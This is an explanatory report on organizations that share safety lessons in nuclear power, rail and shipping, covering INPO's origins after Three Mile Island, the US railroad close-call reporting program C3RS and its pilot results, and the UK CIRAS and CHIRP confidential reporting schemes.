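# Industry bodies for sharing safety lessons in nuclear power, rail and shipping

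## What these bodies do and which accidents produced them

Companies that run nuclear plants, railroads and ships belong to or answer to organizations that try to keep one operator from repeating another's mistake. Some of these organizations collect reports of near misses and share the lessons. Others inspect members' plants with teams that include staff from other companies. None is a government regulator, although some work closely with one and the US railroad program is federally funded. The best known is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US electric utilities set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That accident is also the clearest example of the problem these organizations try to prevent. Engineers at the reactor's supplier and officials in Washington had understood the danger more than a year earlier, but the operators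 in the control room had heard nothing about it.

### The valve at Davis-Besse

Babcock & Wilcox supplied both the reactor damaged at Three Mile Island and the one at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where workers found dangerous corrosion in 2002. In both reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. A relief valve opens when the pressure climbs too high and should close when it drops. If the valve sticks open, the reactor loses cooling water through it, yet the water level that operators watch, in a tank called the pressurizer, can rise. An operator who trusts that level will think there is too much water and turn down the emergency pumps when the fuel needs them.

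At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in September 1977, a valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the water level rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection of water. After about 20 minutes they closed a backup valve on the same line, which stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of its power, and nothing serious followed.

The fullest record of what people did with this knowledge comes from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, both investigated the Davis-Besse event. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of error. About a month later a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote an internal memorandum urging that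 operators get clear instructions. He warned that if the Davis-Besse reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. In April an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, sent Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis of the same misleading signs, and the company took nine months to reply.

Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC were the two organizations best placed to send the warning to every utility with such a reactor, but neither did. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island, and the company had neither told its customers about these failures nor stressed them in its operator training courses. Its training simulator could not reproduce a rising water level together with falling pressure.

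### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, mechanical faults at Three Mile Island's second reactor caused pressure to rise. The relief valve opened and did not close. A light in the control room showed the signal sent to the valve, not its actual position, so the operators believed it had shut. More than 100 alarms went off early on, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Fearing that the system was filling with water, they cut the emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. Coolant leaked through the valve for more than two hours, much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and part of it melted.

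The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. The commission reported before anyone could look inside the reactor, so it could only estimate that the cladding had failed on 90 percent of the fuel rods. One study it cited estimated that between zero and a few tons of fuel had melted.

The accident harmed people living nearby much less than the state of the core would suggest. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, ranks it as the worst accident in US commercial nuclear power but notes that it did not release large amounts of radiation. The Kemeny Commission expected a negligible effect on physical health and identified severe but short-lived mental stress as the main health effect. The damaged reactor never ran again, and the accident was a financial disaster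 for the owner. The commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the company could repair the reactor, and more if it could not.

The commission thought that the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum could have prevented the accident if its readers had heeded it. But in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, Selby, a utility executive, reported that the industry's own analysts had found roughly two dozen contributing factors, and that a small change in almost any one of them would have prevented the damage to the core. By that account, the missing instructions were one cause among many, though an easy one to fix.

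A letter mailed to Three Mile Island in the spring of 1978 might well have still been waiting for attention when the accident happened the following March. According to the Kemeny Commission, reports of events at other plants went first to technical analysts who had no nuclear background or instructions for sorting them. They sometimes took months to pass a summary to the right person. The man in the training department who received the summaries often left them for months more because he had other work, and his department taught only one two-hour class a year on the subject. The plant had not learned much from its own history either. A relief valve had stuck open on the same reactor a year before the accident, and the plant responded by installing the indicator light that later misled the operators.

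### Why the industry set up INPO

The commission called the general fault a lack of "closure." People raised safety questions, and sometimes studied them in depth, but nobody carried them through to a decision or took the answer to those who needed it. The NRC held an enormous amount of information on events at the plants but had no systematic way of searching it for danger signs. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticized the NRC for this in 1978. NRC procedure also helped problems linger, because once staff labeled a problem "generic," meaning it applied to several plants, they could license an individual plant without solving it.

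The commission asked for a restructured regulator with strict standards and substantial penalties, but it also held that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety." Its evidence on training supports this. The training program at Three Mile Island met the NRC's standard, and candidates from the plant scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations. They were nevertheless unprepared for the accident because the standard was shallow. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on his overall average. The commission also thought the regulations had grown so complex that companies spent their effort on proving compliance and came to equate compliance with safety.

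The commission concluded that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence." It wanted this self-policing to supplement government regulation, not replace it. It asked for an industry program with two main parts. The first would set standards for management and operation and independently evaluate how well each company met them. The second would systematically collect and analyze operating experience, the industry's term for recorded events and the lessons drawn from them. This part would include an international network to get the results quickly to the plants they affected, and realistic deadlines for making changes. Because the panel had examined one accident at one plant in depth, it said its advice to the industry applied to the extent that the companies it had studied were typical.

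INPO predates this recommendation. The commission's report of October 30, 1979, already described the institute as "recently created" and suggested it as a possible home for the program. Selby, who ran the Consumers Power Company in Michigan, gave the industry's account that autumn. In April, on the initiative of the utilities' trade association, eight senior utility executives had formed a committee to direct the response to the accident. A parallel industry committee, worried about how companies chose and trained their operators, had proposed the institute, and executives from Duke Power and the Salt River Project led the effort to set it up. It still had no president when Selby spoke. He expected a staff of about 200 and full operation in 1980.

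Selby was open about the motive, saying that the nuclear option "was on trial, probably for its life." He described membership as voluntary but expected that utilities would need it to get nuclear insurance. He was speaking for an industry that wanted to keep the public's trust, and his view that regulation mattered less to real safety than the companies' own efforts went further than anything the commission had said.

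By 1986 the institute had more than 400 staff, according to its president, Pate, in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*. It had started with a small group on loan from the utilities, and people on loan still made up nearly a fifth of its technical staff. Its original programs covered plant evaluations, training and its accreditation, the exchange of operating experience, and help for members who asked for it.

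### Who reports, to whom, and what comes back

The Davis-Besse event of 1977 was a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not. US railroads use the term close call. Identifying a near miss takes judgment, because someone has to decide what could have happened. At 9 percent power, the stuck valve looked like a minor fault until an engineer asked what would have happened at full power and saw that the core could have been damaged.

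The body that receives a confidential report knows who wrote it, but the employer and the regulator do not. Its staff can call the author back to ask what the weather was like or how long the shift had been. They can't do this with an anonymous report, because nobody who receives it knows who wrote it.

A peer review is an inspection of one operator by a team that includes staff from other operators. These staff do the same job at home, so they know what to look for and are hard to fool. But they may go easy on colleagues who will one day inspect them.

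Different kinds of organization use these tools. INPO and its international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), are membership organizations for plant operators. Each member company shares its operating experience and opens its plant to inspection. In return, it receives lessons from other members' plants and a frank assessment of its own plant.

Confidential reporting programs take reports from individual workers, such as train drivers and ship's officers. A third party receives each report, removes details that would identify the worker, and then raises the matter with the company, publishes the lesson, or both. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) does this for US railroad workers. CIRAS and CHIRP are independent programs in the United Kingdom, and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, publishes mariners' accounts through its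 MARS scheme.

Insurers and charterers (the companies that hire ships) check an operator's safety because their own money or cargo is at stake. They then offer the operator a contract or refuse one, and any lesson the operator learns is incidental.

| Body | Origin | Who reports or submits to checks | What comes back | Who pays | Power over the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 1979, after Three Mile Island | US nuclear utilities | Evaluations, lessons from other plants, accreditation of training | The utilities | Pressure from other members; a link to insurance |
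| WANO | 1989, after Chernobyl | Nuclear operators worldwide | Peer reviews, lessons from other plants | Member operators | Pressure from other members |
| C3RS | Federal program for US railroads | Railroad workers | Proposals for fixing the cause | Federal Railroad Administration | None of its own |
| CIRAS | Began in UK rail | Transport workers | The company's answer to the concern | Member companies | None of its own |
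| CHIRP | Began in UK aviation, later extended to shipping | Aircraft and ship crews | Answers and published lessons | Sponsors, through a charitable trust | None of its own |
| MARS | Scheme of the Nautical Institute | Mariners | Published accounts without names | The Nautical Institute | None |
| Insurers | Commercial business | Plant owners and shipowners | Cover, at a price | Policyholders, through premiums | Can refuse cover or charge more |
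| Charterers | Commercial business | Shipowners | A contract of hire | The charterer | Can refuse to hire the ship |

The last column is a more useful way to group these bodies than age or industry. The programs that hear most directly from workers have no power to make companies act. An insurer or a charterer can hurt a company badly, but that makes companies especially reluctant to tell it about embarrassing incidents. INPO tries to get candid reports from companies while also having power over them.

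### From report to check

For a near miss in one place to prevent an accident in another, five things have to happen. Somebody reports the event. Somebody competent analyzes it and works out how much worse it could have been. Somebody turns the analysis into a lesson that people at other sites can use. Those people change a procedure, a piece of equipment or a training course in response. Then somebody from outside checks that they have done it.

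In 1977 and 1978 the reporting and analysis went fairly well. Engineers wrote under their own names to people who could have acted, and at least two of them got the physics right. The process failed at the next step, because nobody sent out the lesson. The later steps were also weak at Three Mile Island. In one smaller case, an NRC audit found faulty radiation monitors at the plant months before the accident, and the Kemeny Commission found that the utility had not corrected them.

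A confidential reporting program would have done little for any of this, because the engineers were not afraid to write. Such programs are useful for events that leave no record. If a reactor loses water for 20 minutes, instruments record it and the company can hardly hide it from the regulator. But a railroad worker who lines a switch the wrong way in an empty yard and notices in time may be the only person who knows, and he may lose his job for mentioning it.

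## Collecting near-miss reports from US railroad workers

In 2002, officials at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US railroad safety, noticed that accidents caused by human error had hardly declined in ten years. Their accident database recorded what had happened but not why. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, attribute the silence of workers who could have explained to discipline and the law. Railroads punished workers for breaking safety rules. Under a 1908 law, injured workers get compensation only if they prove that the railroad was negligent, and get less if they were partly to blame, so after an accident each side benefits from blaming the other.

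The FRA borrowed its remedy from aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. Railroads, unions and officials took two years to negotiate a model agreement for C3RS. The FRA's team then spent several more years looking for railroads willing to try it, and four agreed while three declined.

### One report, from the switch to the fix

A railroad switch is a set of movable rails that sends a train onto one of two tracks. If a train enters from one of those tracks while the switch is set for the other, its wheels force the rails across and damage the switch. Railroaders call this a run-through switch. That train may continue unharmed, but the next one can derail. Workers at one pilot railroad told Ranney and colleagues that crews used to repair these switches themselves without telling managers, and that they sometimes got the repair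 wrong and the next train derailed.

Suppose a conductor at Norfolk Southern, a large freight railroad, forgets to set a yard switch and his train runs through it. His rights and duties are in SMART-TD's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the agreement his union signed with the railroad, the engineers' union and the FRA. He must tell his supervisor about the switch, as the operating rules require, so that somebody can repair it. He must also send NASA a written report within 48 hours of the incident.

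A NASA analyst reads each report and may phone the worker who sent it for more details. If NASA accepts the report, it mails the worker a receipt called an ID strip and keeps no record of who they are. The analyst then removes names, the exact time and place, and anything else that would point to fewer than three people. If NASA can't disguise the worker well enough, it doesn't pass the report to the railroad.

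In this example the supervisor already knows who ran through the switch, but the conductor files a report because it protects him from punishment. He can also tell NASA things he might keep from his boss, like the fact that he was exhausted or couldn't see which way the switch was set. Other reports describe events, such as speeding and near collisions, that managers would not otherwise have heard about. According to Ranney and colleagues, these made up 56 percent of reports (910 of them) in three of the pilots.

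The report, with names removed, goes to a Peer Review Team, which studies reports rather than inspecting other companies. At Norfolk Southern, the team has equal numbers of managers and union members from the railroad, plus FRA staff, and meets about twice a month. Members keep asking why the event happened until they reach causes that somebody can fix, such as a tired crew, a misheard radio message, or pressure on the yard to keep trains moving. They settle on causes and remedies by consensus. For run-through switches, teams in the pilots proposed reflective markers that show which way a switch is set, better lighting, fresh paint, and a leaflet on how to work remote-controlled switches.

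The Peer Review Team can only make recommendations, which a support team accepts, changes or rejects. In the early pilots, the support team consisted of middle and senior managers, who could spend money and change company rules. At Norfolk Southern, union members hold half the seats on the support team. The support team has to tell the Peer Review Team what the railroad did in response, or why it did nothing.

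Employees should then hear about the result through newsletters, signs and training. All four pilots did this poorly. Some workers interviewed by Ranney and colleagues could not name one change the program had led to. Teams had too little time to write newsletters and worried about revealing who had filed reports. *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also describes communication as a weak point.

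### What the agreement protects

Norfolk Southern promises not to discipline a worker for an event in an accepted report, even with a written warning. The FRA promises not to fine the worker or the railroad for it. Engineers and conductors also keep their certification, the license they need under federal law to do their jobs. This required a waiver, because federal regulations otherwise make a railroad revoke the certification of anyone who breaks certain operating rules.

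NASA turns away reports of the following events:

- an injury, an illness or any medical treatment;
- an accident with damage above the amount that railroads must report to the FRA ($9,200 in 2010);
- a release of hazardous material;
- a deliberate violation, including alcohol or drug use;
- sabotage or another crime;
- a personal grievance, or anything unrelated to railroad safety.

A worker also loses protection if a manager sees the violation as it happens and tells him within two hours, or if the automatic braking system stops his train and the railroad tells him within 24 hours. But a manager who finds the violation later, in the locomotive's data recorder, can't punish a worker who reported it in time. Unauthorized use of a phone or other electronic device is never protected. During the 12-month pilot, a worker could claim protection for at most two run-through switches.

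The 48-hour deadline is common. According to NASA, most current agreements allow either 48 hours or three business days.

### What happened at the four pilots

The pilots began at Union Pacific's North Platte yard and the surrounding lines in February 2007, Canadian Pacific's Chicago area in April 2008, New Jersey Transit in October 2009, and Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, in February 2011. Union Pacific started with about 2,500 eligible workers and Canadian Pacific with about 350. Ranney and colleagues followed each pilot for about five years. Most of these researchers worked for the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research center, or its contractors. The FRA both sponsored the program and paid for the evaluation.

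The railroads asked to stay anonymous in the results, so the evaluation calls them Sites 1 to 4. Sites 1 and 4 are the freight railroads, and Sites 2 and 3 are the passenger railroads.

| Site | Derailments counted | Baseline | Follow-up | Change | Comparison site | Workers' survey, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those caused by human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 3 years before C3RS and its first 6 months | 4.75 years | 4.85 to 2.87 (down 41%) | Yes: 2.15 to 2.35, no significant change | Better views of supervisors and management; mixed on coworkers |
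| 2 | Those caused by run-through switches, per month | 3.9 years before C3RS and 7 scattered months of low use | 3.75 years of high use | 0.80 to 0.56 (down 30%) | None | Better views of supervisors and coworkers; mixed on management |
| 3 | All yard derailments, per month | 4.2 years | 4.5 years | 3.2 to 2.6 (down 20%, not significant) | None | Better on all three, by the railroad's own survey, without significance tests |
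| 4 | All derailments, per year | About 4 years before C3RS, up to the first fixes | The rest of the pilot | 22 to 15 (down 32%) | Yes: 391 to 234 (down 40%) | Better views of supervisors; mixed on the rest |

The best evidence for C3RS comes from Site 1, where derailments caused by human error fell by two-fifths while they stayed flat at a similar location without C3RS on the same railroad. This comparison calls for caution because Site 1 started with more than twice the other site's derailment rate, so it had further to fall. Another large safety program also began at Site 1 around the second year, when C3RS reports dropped off. The evaluators had rejected a different comparison site because it had a competing safety program.

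At Site 2, the evaluators compared months in which workers reported at least one run-through switch with months in which they reported none. They adjusted for snowfall because snow also causes derailments and was unusually heavy in the C3RS years. They estimated that the drop would have been close to 50 percent without the extra snow.

The drop probably happened because workers could now admit to a run-through switch without punishment, so managers heard about it and repaired the switch before the next train. The Peer Review Team had also proposed ways to prevent run-throughs, but its members weren't sure these worked, because run-throughs kept happening. If this explanation is right, Site 2 gained more from the promise not to punish than from the confidential analysis.

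Records from Site 1 fit this too. Entries in its safety database for a category made up mainly of run-through switches rose from 0.3 a month to 2.8. Most of the increase probably came from events that crews used to hide, since a ninefold rise in carelessness is unlikely. The cost of accidents caused by human error then fell by 53 percent relative to traffic, but that fall could be due to chance, and the calculation leaves out one month in which a single derailment cost more than $2 million.

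Site 4 showed no benefit. Its derailments fell by 32 percent, while those in the parts of the same railroad without C3RS fell by 40 percent. Derailments caused by human error fell by similar amounts, 41 percent at Site 4 and 39 percent elsewhere.

Injuries to train crews and similar staff at Site 2 averaged 7.6 a month during three years of active work on fixes, 18 percent below the average of 9.3 for the years before C3RS and a later slack period. Disciplinary hearings at Site 3 fell by 39 percent, which the evaluators valued at $890,000 in avoided costs. But an accepted report prevents a hearing, so some of that fall would have happened even if nobody had worked more safely. The evaluators rejected lost certifications as a measure of speeding for the same reason.

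The survey results varied less between sites than the derailment results did. Workers at all four sites came to see their supervisors as fairer and easier to deal with, and at Sites 1, 3 and 4 they grew more comfortable raising concerns. But perceived fairness rose more at Site 4, where safety didn't improve, than at Site 2, where derailments fell, so better relations with supervisors may be worth having but are a poor measure of safety. The sites differed more in workers' willingness to report. The share willing to do so rose from about half to 83 percent at Sites 1 and 2, but fell from 82 to 62 percent at Site 4. Most of the Site 4 workers who wouldn't report said it was too much bother, while others feared punishment or expected nothing to change.

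### What a before-and-after comparison can't rule out

Site 4 shows the main weakness of comparing one place before and after a change. Without the comparison data, its 32 percent drop would have looked like a bigger success than those at Sites 2 and 3. Those two sites had no comparison data, so the evaluators could not tell whether derailments were falling across their railroads for some other reason, such as better track or new equipment.

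Regression to the mean is a different problem. Derailment counts go up and down by chance, so if a railroad joins a safety program after an unusually bad stretch, the next few years will probably be better even if the program does nothing. A comparison site doesn't fully solve this, because it may not have had a bad stretch to recover from. Some of the improvement at Site 1 could be regression to the mean, since the pilot location began so much worse than its comparison.

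Ranney and colleagues made several checks that bear on these problems. They plotted cumulative derailments against the number of cars moved or against time. A steady rate gives a straight line on such a plot and a change in rate bends it, so a decline that began before C3RS would be visible. They also tested whether derailments came in clusters, and an outside statistician reviewed the work. They used baselines of three to four years so that one bad year would count for less. Regression to the mean is also less of a worry because the FRA's team recruited railroads for their size, their interest and the trust between managers and unions, rather than for a bad record. But a railroad where managers and unions trust each other might have been getting safer anyway.

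The evaluators also chose what to count at each site partly by asking people there what had changed or might be expected to change. This was sensible because each team had worked on different hazards. But it means that the four results measure different things, and that the evaluators were more likely to choose measures that people at the site already thought were improving.

C3RS probably reduced derailments at Site 1 and may have done so at Site 2. The result at Site 3 is too weak to add much. Derailments didn't rise at any of the four sites, which is some evidence against the fear that workers who can't be punished will get careless.

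### Why two pilots lasted and two ended

Both passenger railroads stayed in the program and both freight railroads left. Several problems help explain why Site 4, one of the freight railroads, left. Its workers filed about three reports a month for every 100 eligible employees, at least twice the rate at any other site, but many treated the form as a way out of trouble and gave too few details for the team to find causes. Union members didn't help put fixes in place, and the original support team didn't do its job. Several arguments over who qualified for protection ended with the railroad punishing the worker who had reported, and workers then wrote even less.

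When Site 4 tried to change its agreement, one question was whether a single report should protect a whole crew or every member should have to file. The team wanted more information than it was getting, but the national unions were wary of requiring everyone to report, and the two sides never agreed.

Site 1 left the program despite having the best derailment result. During the first three pilots, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics received the reports, and a federal law let it keep them confidential in their original form. The FRA later moved reporting at all sites to NASA, which removes names from the reports, destroys the originals and puts the edited versions in a public, searchable database. Managers and union members at Site 1 feared that the public would recognize their railroad. The FRA would not extend its waiver outside the national program, and the railroad withdrew, although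 it later used similar ideas in its own program.

Sites 2 and 3 also had disputes and had to renegotiate. One union at Site 2 considered pulling out over whether the railroad could punish a worker who had several close calls in a day. But at these sites the railroad, its unions and the FRA eventually reached agreement. By 2019, C3RS had eight railroads, all of which ran passenger trains.

### The program since 2019

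More railroads joined around 2020, and the FRA asked the Volpe Center for another evaluation. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) used focus groups at five railroads, workshops and surveys, with work running from September 2022 to June 2024. Workers trusted NASA to keep their names secret, although keeping them secret was harder at small railroads. As in the pilots, there were also complaints about thin reports, slow processing, staff turnover, and managers who didn't treat the program as their own. Most railroads tracked reports and fixes so informally that the evaluators had trouble measuring results for individual railroads.

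Of 232 fixes sorted by type, about 44 percent changed procedures, training or supervision, and 27 percent were signs, job aids or messages. Another 14 percent concerned workers' own behavior, such as wearing protective equipment. Only 15.5 percent changed the equipment or the physical layout. That is a little disappointing, because a physical change such as better lighting at a switch still helps a conductor who is tired and has forgotten his training.

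By then the large (Class I) freight railroads were under pressure to join C3RS. In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The next month they all promised to join. In August the FRA granted Norfolk Southern and five others the waivers from federal certification rules that they needed to take part.

Few workers were covered at first. Norfolk Southern joined in January 2024 with a one-year pilot for about 1,000 workers, according to the US Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety, Finalizes Norfolk Southern Railway* (2024). The pilot covered engineers, conductors and other train staff based in Atlanta, Elkhart and Roanoke. BNSF Railway then announced a one-year pilot for about 650 train dispatchers. Together, the two pilots reached fewer than 2 percent of the more than 100,000 employees who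 the Department of Transportation thought could benefit from wider Class I membership.

The engineers' union, BLET, citing a university investigation, says the Class I railroads resisted because they want to keep the power to discipline workers. The union has an interest in that explanation, and Site 1's departure suggests that fear of exposure mattered as well. Still, Site 1's managers later hesitated to rejoin partly because they disliked protecting workers from discipline for events the railroad already knew about, such as a run-through switch.

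Elsewhere the program has kept growing. NASA has received more than 30,000 reports since 2011. *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, an undated opinion article in the magazine Trains, says more than 25 railroads have adopted C3RS. Some have left, including several during the 2022–2024 evaluation, so current membership may be lower. According to PRIA, a website that summarizes federal rules, since May 28, 2026, an engineer or conductor can't lose certification over an event in an accepted report, and railroads no longer need a waiver to provide this protection.

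The latest evidence is the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration*, published in July 2026. It doesn't name the railroad, but the pilot's design matches Norfolk Southern's, which covered engineers and conductors at three terminals for 12 months. Volpe researchers spoke to the teams during the first nine months. They looked at how the railroad ran the pilot and gave no accident figures, so the evaluation can't show whether anyone was safer.

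The pilot benefited from the railroad's safety department, which did much of the organizing, and from a Peer Review Team at each terminal whose members knew the local tracks. But workers didn't trust it. The railroad had dropped earlier safety programs after a year, and this one was also due to last a year. Staff introduced the pilot over two days in the rooms where crews report for work, so anyone off duty or hired later missed the introduction. Many reports again lacked detail. The railroad later extended the pilot to about 18 months, still much shorter than the five years the FRA had asked of the first four railroads.

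The separate teams also did not share their lessons with each other. One team found that crews were using outdated terminology, decided this was a hazard, and corrected it at its own terminal. When the researchers asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not suggested correcting it there.

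## Independent go-betweens in UK transport: CIRAS and CHIRP

Unlike C3RS, which works inside each railroad, two British programs work from outside the company. CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service, takes safety concerns from transport workers, many of them on the railways. CHIRP takes them from people who work with aircraft and ships. Both pass concerns to a company without naming the person who raised them and relay the company's reply to that person, but neither can order a company to act.

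### How the programs began

In the mid-1990s ScotRail, which ran Scotland's passenger trains, was worried about drivers passing red signals and paid psychologists at the University of Strathclyde to study human error. The university describes the study in *Improved railway safety through the implementation of a confidential incident reporting*, which it submitted to a national assessment of research. Drivers told the psychologists that staff often knew about dangerous conditions and habits but kept quiet because they feared blame or felt pressure to meet targets and cut costs.

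The team began a two-year pilot of confidential reporting in 1996. According to Times Higher Education, the researchers kept their database on a computer with no network connection, removed the data each night and locked it in a safe. They also replaced place names with a code, because the location alone could identify a driver on a quiet route.

Other companies in Scotland joined. After a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, the industry extended CIRAS to the whole main line (Langer, Miles and Morris, 2017, *Mitigating safety risk through confidential reporting*). By March 2003, 77,000 staff had enrolled and the national scheme had received more than 2,500 reports, according to CIRAS's *Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System for the U.K. Rail Industry*. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the crash, supported CIRAS but hoped the industry's culture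 would eventually make it unnecessary.

CHIRP started in aviation and later moved into shipping, where its findings go back to 2003. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency drew on CHIRP's first decade of maritime findings for the "Deadly Dozen," a list of human factors that CHIRP still uses to classify reports.

### Who owns them and who pays

| | CIRAS | CHIRP |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Company limited by guarantee; not-for-profit subsidiary of the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) | Charity and company limited by guarantee |
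| Funders | About 2,000 member organizations | The aviation regulator for aviation; mainly five charitable bodies for shipping |
| Board | Directors with an independent chair | Up to 12 trustees, one nominated by the aviation regulator |
| Members | Transport operators and their suppliers | Individuals, mostly from its volunteer advisory boards |
| Advisers | One committee of member companies, unions and independent experts | Six boards with nearly 200 volunteers |
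| Coverage | Rail, bus, tram, highways and ports in the UK and Ireland | Aviation in UK airspace; shipping worldwide |

CIRAS is funded by subscriptions from the companies it questions. CIRAS's *About us* describes it as financially and operationally independent of RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, which took it over from a charitable trust in 2008. The rail union RMT was less sure, and Cash (2017), in *Head Office Circular NP/092/17*, told union branches that CIRAS must stay separate from "undue rail industry interference" and that its leaders were worried about planned changes to its structure. RSSB's chief executive, Mark Phillips, was also a CIRAS director when he gave his views in *We need to maintain vigilance*. CIRAS later invited RMT to return to its former seat on the advisory committee, and the union's health and safety officer joined in 2021.

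CHIRP has a similar problem with its aviation program, whose only funder is the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) explains that the charity keeps its own computer systems, which the CAA can't access, and removes identities from any information it gives the regulator. This protects the people who report, but the program still depends on the CAA's money. The maritime program relies on grants of between £21,000 and £65,000 a year, several for fixed terms. CHIRP spent about £538,000 on both programs in the year to March 2025.

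### A loophole on the railway and a fall from a yacht

A worker can contact CIRAS by phone, app, online form or post. An analyst interviews the worker, writes up the concern and sends it to the company, which investigates and replies by a deadline. CIRAS passes the reply to the worker and asks both sides for feedback. Once it closes the report, CIRAS destroys any details that identify the worker.

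The analyst leaves out job titles and names a location only if enough people work there. If the worker has already complained somewhere else, the analyst asks what words they used, to avoid repeating them.

In 2009–10, CIRAS learned that train drivers had found a loophole in the rules on emergency speed restrictions that let them exceed the limit. The concern was easy to anonymise because it could be explained without describing anyone's journey, and the company could check it without knowing who had raised it. In response, the industry changed its national Rule Book and a technical standard to prevent a derailment from excessive speed. Workers can read about cases like this in a CIRAS newsletter, and staff of member companies can look up reports online.

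CHIRP shows its reports to an advisory board of volunteers who know the work. If the reporter agrees, CHIRP then removes identifying details and contacts the company, the regulator or the ship's flag state (the country where the ship is registered). The exchange can take several months.

During 2024–25, CHIRP received several reports of dangerous work at height on superyachts. In one incident, a safety line detached and someone fell into the water. Another concern was that builders were fitting new yachts with too few points for attaching a harness. Together, the reports pointed to a wider failure to follow safe practice, which a single report might not have shown. CHIRP took the matter to the seven states whose flags most of the world's superyachts fly, and they agreed to raise it directly with captains and owners. CHIRP also publishes lessons in its FEEDBACK newsletters, including four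 issues for superyacht crews that year. But it was still receiving as many reports about work at height as before.

### How many reports, and what they are about

The University of Strathclyde gives yearly figures for CIRAS up to 2012, and CIRAS's *Here's what people told us about in 2019/2020* gives the latest public count.

| Year | Reports to CIRAS | Changes that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | More than 300 | 32 |
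| 2009–10 | 561 | 117 |
| 2010–11 | 679 | Not stated |
| 2011–12 | 855 | In half of all reports |
| 2019–20 | 250 | Not public |

The university also says that 45 percent of the 2,228 reports received between 2008 and 2012 led to tangible improvements, and that about a third gave the company new information. These totals are hard to reconcile with the yearly figures, which add up to about 2,400 reports. The overall figure could be 45 percent only if more than 60 percent of the 2010–11 reports led to a change. The share of reports leading to a change also rose from about a tenth to a half in three years, so CIRAS may have redefined what counted as one.

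The 2019–20 count is less than a third of the 2011–12 one. CIRAS now keeps its yearly summaries, including the actions that followed reports, behind a login for member organizations. In CIRAS's *Our members survey*, carried out in late 2025, even member companies' representatives asked for an annual summary and a better view of the data.

In 2019–20 the most common subject of reports to CIRAS was health and wellbeing, followed by equipment. More recently it has been rules and procedures. CIRAS's *Periodic insights 25/26* mentions a platform where staff dispatched the same type of train in several different ways. Train crew sent the largest share of reports in 2025–26, as they had in the previous two years.

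CHIRP received 477 aviation reports in 2024–25 and raised 69 of them with outside bodies. Cabin crew sent 354 of the reports, writing about rosters, rest, fatigue, and too little time to secure the cabin before departure. Pilots of commercial aircraft sent only 52, many of them about company policies and distrust of management. Some pilots were afraid to use their own company's reporting system.

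The maritime program received 300 reports, compared with a five-year average of 224, and took up 73 with outside bodies. Companies shared another 980 reports from their own systems. CHIRP traced many problems at sea to crews who had too much work for the time and people available, and so took shortcuts or did jobs without proper training or briefing.

### What standing outside the employer costs and gains

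CIRAS and CHIRP can only keep a worker's name secret. Unlike C3RS, they can't protect the worker from discipline, so a driver whose manager already has the data from the train gains no protection by reporting to them.

This probably affects how much people report. In its first three years as a national scheme, CIRAS received roughly one report a year for every 100 enrolled staff. The busiest of the first US pilot schemes received about three a month. It may also affect what people report, since the main subjects of CIRAS and CHIRP reports are mostly conditions that somebody else controls, such as rosters and equipment, rather than the worker's own mistakes. An exception is general aviation, where private pilots have no employer to punish them and CHIRP's reports mostly concern individuals' own errors.

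The British programs also lack a joint team of managers and union members at each company to work out causes and remedies. CIRAS once had something close to this, a liaison group in each region where companies and unions discussed the reports. Railtrack (which owned the tracks), London Underground and Chiltern Railways used one of these groups to fix a problem that needed work from all three. The present advisory committee includes unions but may meet only three times a year, which is not often enough to work through individual cases.

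A worker can report a danger to CIRAS even if it is at a company that doesn't employ them. This is useful on a railway, where contractors move between sites and several companies share the same track. Analysts can also combine reports that no single employer would see together. In the early 2000s, drivers across the country told CIRAS that the headlights on some new trains were dazzling them. The remedy was to check headlight alignment more carefully, and the industry's safety body revised the national standard. CHIRP did something similar with enclosed spaces on ships, where the air can be poisonous or short of oxygen. Regulations require warning signs but there is no standard symbol, so CHIRP designed signs and submitted them to the British Standards Institution.

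### Whether there are enough reports to show trends

Commercial pilots' reports to CHIRP fell from 98 to 52 in a year. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance. Pilots may have had fewer worries, trusted their companies more, or forgotten that CHIRP existed, and CHIRP doesn't yet know whether to be "concerned or reassured." It also had too few reports from engineers and drone operators to draw conclusions about their main problems.

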